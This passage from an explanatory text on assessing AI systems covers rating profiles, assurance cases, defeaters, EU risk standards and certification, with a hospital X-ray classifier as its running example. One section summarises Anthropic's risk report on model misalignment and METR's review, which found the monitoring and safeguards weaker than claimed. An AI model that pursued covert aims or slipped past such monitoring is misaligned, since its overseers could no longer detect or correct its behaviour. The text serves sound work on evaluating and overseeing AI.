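A profile shows the results for each factor without combining them. For example, VDE SPEC 90012, published in 2022 by the German electrical engineering association VDE, uses a scale from A to G, like the energy label on a refrigerator. It gives a system a separate letter for each of five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. It sets no minimum, so buyers decide which letters they need.

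Each value has criteria, each criterion has indicators, and each indicator has "observables", the graded answers that the letter rating depends on. For fairness, one criterion might be that the maker has looked for bias. An indicator might be whether the maker compared error rates between groups, and the best observable might be "by sex and age, for every release".

If the X-ray classifier had a B for everything except a D for fairness, the hospital would notice the D at once. But each letter summarises several indicators, so assessors must still combine results, though on a smaller scale. Adversarial robustness has no letter of its own, so a classifier that is easy to fool might still get a good reliability grade.

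The hospital could learn more from a profile based on its own measures:

| Measure | Result | Hospital's limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases caught | 85% (77 to 91%) | at least 80% | Probably passes |
| Fall in urgent cases caught on noisy images | 30 points | at most 5 points | Fails |
| Difference in miss rates between women and men | 0.10 (−0.04 to 0.24) | at most 0.05 | Unclear |
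| Robust accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack | at most 0.58 | none, because the network is closed | For information |
| Advantage of a membership inference attack | 0.10 | at most 0.15 | Passes |

A table like this shows the uncertainty, and a hospital with different needs could apply its own limits to the same results. But the table doesn't determine what to do about the unclear result, so two managers could read it and reach opposite decisions.

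### Fraunhofer's cross-factor review

The Fraunhofer catalog makes someone responsible for that last step and requires written reasons. Poretschkin and colleagues set out a procedure that goes from single risks to the whole application:

1. Describe what the application does, where people will use it and how it is built.
2. For each of the six dimensions, rate the need for protection as low, medium or high, according to the harm a failure could do. A dimension with a low rating needs no further examination.
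3. In each risk area of the remaining dimensions, analyse the risks and set objectives.
4. Choose criteria for deciding whether the application meets the objectives, with numbers where possible.
5. Document the measures taken in the data, the AI component, its embedding and its operation.
6. Judge each risk area against its criteria, then summarise the dimension and any risks that remain.
7. Compare the dimensions, weigh the conflicts between them and judge the application as a whole.

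For the X-ray classifier, the fairness assessor may want to keep records of patients' sex and ethnicity to compare miss rates across groups, while the data-protection assessor wants to delete them. Each request is reasonable within its own dimension, so the conflict may only become obvious in the last step. The reviewer might let the maker keep these records in a separate test set that only a few people can open.

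The reviewer can also accept a weakness in the model if a safeguard outside the model makes up for it. A classifier that is often overconfident might be acceptable if radiologists read every unflagged image within half an hour, even though it would fail a fixed threshold for overconfidence.

The drawback is that two competent reviewers can read the same file and reach different judgements, with no formula to show which is wrong. Their written reasons at least let a third person see where they disagree.

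### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides a top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Engineers have long written such cases for aircraft and nuclear plants.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to machine-learning components. AMLAS, developed at the University of York, has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Teams carry out this work alongside development and may have to return to any earlier stage if a test fails.

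The team must first turn a requirement for the whole system into one for the model. The hospital takes 200 X-rays a day, and about 20 of them are urgent. If it decides that at most four of those 20 patients may end up in the routine queue, the model must catch at least 80 per cent of urgent cases. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing such limits on the performance of an existing system, on standards, or on the views of people who know the setting. For cancer screening from X-rays, they would consider how well human experts do and how closely a clinician checks the output.

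A shortened case for the classifier might look like this:

- Claim 1: In this hospital, the classifier meets the safety requirements that the hospital has given it. Context: the images come from the hospital's own machines, and a radiologist reads every unflagged image within four hours. Assumption: the hospital chose the right requirements.
  - Claim 2: The trained model meets the requirements.
    - Claim 2.1: The requirements for the model express what the hospital needs. Evidence: a review by radiologists and a simulation of the queue.
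    - Claim 2.2: The model catches at least 80 per cent of urgent cases. Evidence: a test on images that the developers never saw.
    - Claim 2.3: That share falls by at most five points on grainy or tilted images. Evidence: tests with noise and rotation.
    - Claim 2.4: The data and the training process were sound. Evidence: records of where the images came from, who labelled them and how the team chose the model.
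  - Claim 3: The classifier still meets the requirements once it is installed. Evidence: a trial on the hospital's network, including a deliberate crash to check the alarm.

The hospital's noise test contradicts claim 2.3, because the share of urgent cases caught fell by 30 percentage points. Under separate thresholds, the classifier would fail. With an assurance case, the hospital could replace the ageing detector that produces the grainy images, state in the context that only the new machines are in use, and narrow the claim to match. The argument would then hold as long as the old detector stayed out of use.

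Claim 2.4 matters because bad data can make every test result misleading. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements over the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. They also cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training patients were 93.6 per cent male.

This process takes a lot of paperwork. AMLAS produces 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). The paper works through a complete safety case for a pedestrian-detecting emergency brake that existed only in a simulator and covered a very limited set of driving conditions.

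### From safety to fairness

AMLAS always requires claims about performance and robustness, but it includes security or interpretability only where they affect safety. The case above could therefore succeed even if the maker had obtained every training image without consent.

Burr and Leslie's *Ethical Assurance* (2021) extends the method to goals such as fairness, accountability, explainability and sustainability. The top claim might be that the classifier doesn't disadvantage women. Its sub-claims could be that miss rates differ by less than 0.05, that radiologists don't overrule correct flags more often for women, and that patients had a say in choosing the measure. Burr and Leslie consider such participation necessary for a case to be morally legitimate, and they hope it will also address the suspicion of "ethics washing". They want developers to build the case throughout a project, because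 an audit at the end comes too late to change how people worked.

An ethical case is harder to complete than a safety case because people disagree more about what would make the top claim true. As the two-hospital example showed, a classifier can have equal miss rates and very unequal false-alarm rates. A case built on miss rates alone could be logically valid and still fail to persuade the patients who get the false alarms. But those patients can at least see which measure the maker chose and challenge that choice.

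### Three objections

The method starts from the desired conclusion and works down to the evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that this invites confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather they look for ways it could be unsafe.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and did not identify the dangers it should have. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown successfully for about 30 years.

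A case can also have gaps that nobody sees. If no one thinks of a heart-monitor wire lying along the edge of a lung, the case will have no claim about wires, even though every claim it does have may be well supported. A neat diagram can make this worse by giving readers the impression that the case is complete.

The third objection is that assessors have no agreed way to combine their confidence in the separate claims. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true, and the assessor is 95 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, confidence in all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If they must be all true or all false, it is 95 per cent, and in the worst case it is 50 per cent. The assessor seldom knows which applies, because claims can share a weakness. Wrong labels, for example, would undermine the tests of both performance and robustness. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway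 (2017) reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that they could give implausible results.

### Recorded doubts

One reply to the first two objections is to make people write down reasons the argument might be wrong, which safety engineers call "defeaters". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a general template for defeaters and another for confidence in evidence, so that known problems with machine learning become part of the case. The team behind it held two workshops to look for defeaters, with British defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany.

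For claim 2.2, a defeater might be that the test images were taken in the same week as the training images, and some came from the same patients. The maker would have to answer it, perhaps by repeating the test on images from another year, or leave it in the case as an open doubt.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0, first set out in 2020, is built around such doubts. An author who divides a claim into sub-claims must explain why together they are enough to establish it. Authors also weigh evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose a classifier that meets the noise requirement has a 95 per cent chance of passing a small noise test, and one that doesn't has a 60 per cent chance. A pass is then only 1.6 times as likely for the good classifier, so it is weak evidence. If a larger test cut the bad classifier's chance to 5 per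 cent and left the good one's unchanged, a pass would be 19 times as likely for the good classifier.

Bloomfield and Rushby assess confidence by considering the positive argument, the attempts to defeat it and the doubts that remain, instead of trying to reduce it to one number. This seems the right response to the calculation with ten claims, although someone then has to decide when the remaining doubts are small enough.

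### Independent review and Anthropic's risk report

Another reply is to have outsiders check the argument. This isn't always enough, as an independent adviser approved the Nimrod's safety case without checking it properly. A recent example from another part of AI shows what a more careful review can add.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's own AI models. Its argument about misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend, has eight main claims, several with sub-claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others concern how likely safeguards are to limit the harm. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. It had previously called the risk very low, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out.

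*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the argument. It was written for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The reviewers' best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

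METR and Anthropic thus gave the same verdict for different reasons, and the reason affects how long the verdict holds. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, that verdict may stop holding as soon as Anthropic trains a more capable one. Similarly, if the X-ray classifier is acceptable only because radiologists read every image within 20 minutes, the hospital has to judge it again when two radiologists leave. A single score or a row of passes would not have shown what each verdict depended on.

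Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

METR's other reviews suggest that outsiders can find flaws in such arguments. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had much more access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition. In that review, it agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

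There is much less evidence on how many flaws reviewers miss. The hospital could get a rough estimate by having two people review the same case separately. If one finds eight flaws, the other finds six, and four are the same, the estimated total is

8 × 6 / 4 = 12

Together the two reviewers have found ten flaws, so about two probably remain. The estimate is too low if some flaws are so subtle that both tend to miss them.

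Reviewers also need claims that they can test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. It also argues that methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are not settled. A hospital has an easier task because it can count missed collapsed lungs.

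### Overall residual risk in prEN 18228

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act also requires an overall judgement. The provider of a high-risk system must judge that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, sets out a process for making these judgements. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and treats risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity.

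The provider sets criteria for acceptable risk and uses a separate process to set criteria for the overall residual risk. It then identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, tests the system and applies controls. After checking what remains of each risk and whether the controls are complete, it evaluates the overall residual risk.

The last step can change the result. Suppose the maker of the X-ray classifier accepts at most 0.20 serious injuries a year at one hospital from any single hazard, and at most 0.40 from all hazards together.

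| Hazard | Expected serious injuries a year |
|---|---|
| Missed cases on faint images | 0.18 |
| Grainy images | 0.15 |
| A crash that nobody notices | 0.10 |
| Tampering with images | 0.04 |
| Wires and other objects | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.50 |

Every hazard is within its limit, but the total is too high. Adding the hazards up also assumes that they don't make one another worse, which may be wrong for an image that is both faint and grainy.

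A leak of patients' data interferes with a fundamental right, and it cannot be added to a total of injuries. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for such interference, but the provider still has to judge whether both kinds of risk are acceptable in the same product. ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, has manufacturers weigh the overall residual risk against the device's benefits. For the classifier, the main benefit is how many urgent patients a radiologist sees sooner.

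CEN-CENELEC requires objective criteria but doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk. Two makers could therefore follow the same process, with one setting a limit of 0.40 injuries a year and the other a limit of 4. The second would have to justify its limit, because the provider must also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and competing products might cause far fewer injuries.

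The draft also refers readers to Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework for logging, transparency and human oversight, but that part now covers only logging.

### What certificates show

The maker may offer the hospital a certificate instead of an argument. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for the management system of an organisation that develops or uses AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has suitable policies, responsibilities and procedures, and whether it follows them. According to the certification company SGS, ISO/IEC 42006 sets additional requirements for the bodies that carry out these audits. EN 18286 also covers how a provider runs its work.

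Neither standard measures a classifier's robustness. A certified maker could sell one classifier with a robust accuracy of 0.70 and another with a robust accuracy of zero. The certificate is still of some use, because a maker with a working procedure for complaints and updates is more likely to fix a fault that the hospital reports and to have complete test records.

A product certificate is closer to what the hospital wants because it states that a particular product meets particular requirements. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems, ISO/IEC 17065 to bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17025 to testing laboratories. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a European report that covers all of these and identifies gaps in existing schemes for AI. A product certificate is informative only about the requirements it covers,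 so if they include a noise test but no test under attack, it provides no evidence about adversarial examples.

### Projects on assessing AI systems

The rules for issuing such certificates form a conformity assessment scheme, which specifies the requirements, the tests, who may carry them out, and what happens when the product changes. ISO/IEC 42007 will give guidance on developing and running such schemes for AI systems. A joint group of SC 42 and CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, is writing it. The consultation on the August draft ends on 3 November, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026). The German accreditation body DAkkS describes ISO/IEC 42007 as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17067, the standard on product certification schemes.

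Because 42007 is a high-level framework, whoever sets up a scheme for X-ray classifiers must still choose the measures and limits. Two other ISO/IEC projects cover narrower parts of the work. One of them, 26582, concerns functional correctness, the natural starting point for a product certificate.

Project 26741 concerns how to describe the system under assessment. The description matters because a classifier's results depend on the version of the model, the cut-off for "urgent", the X-ray machines and any program that rejects suspicious images. If the certificate gives only the product's name, the hospital can't tell whether the assessor tested the version it is about to install.
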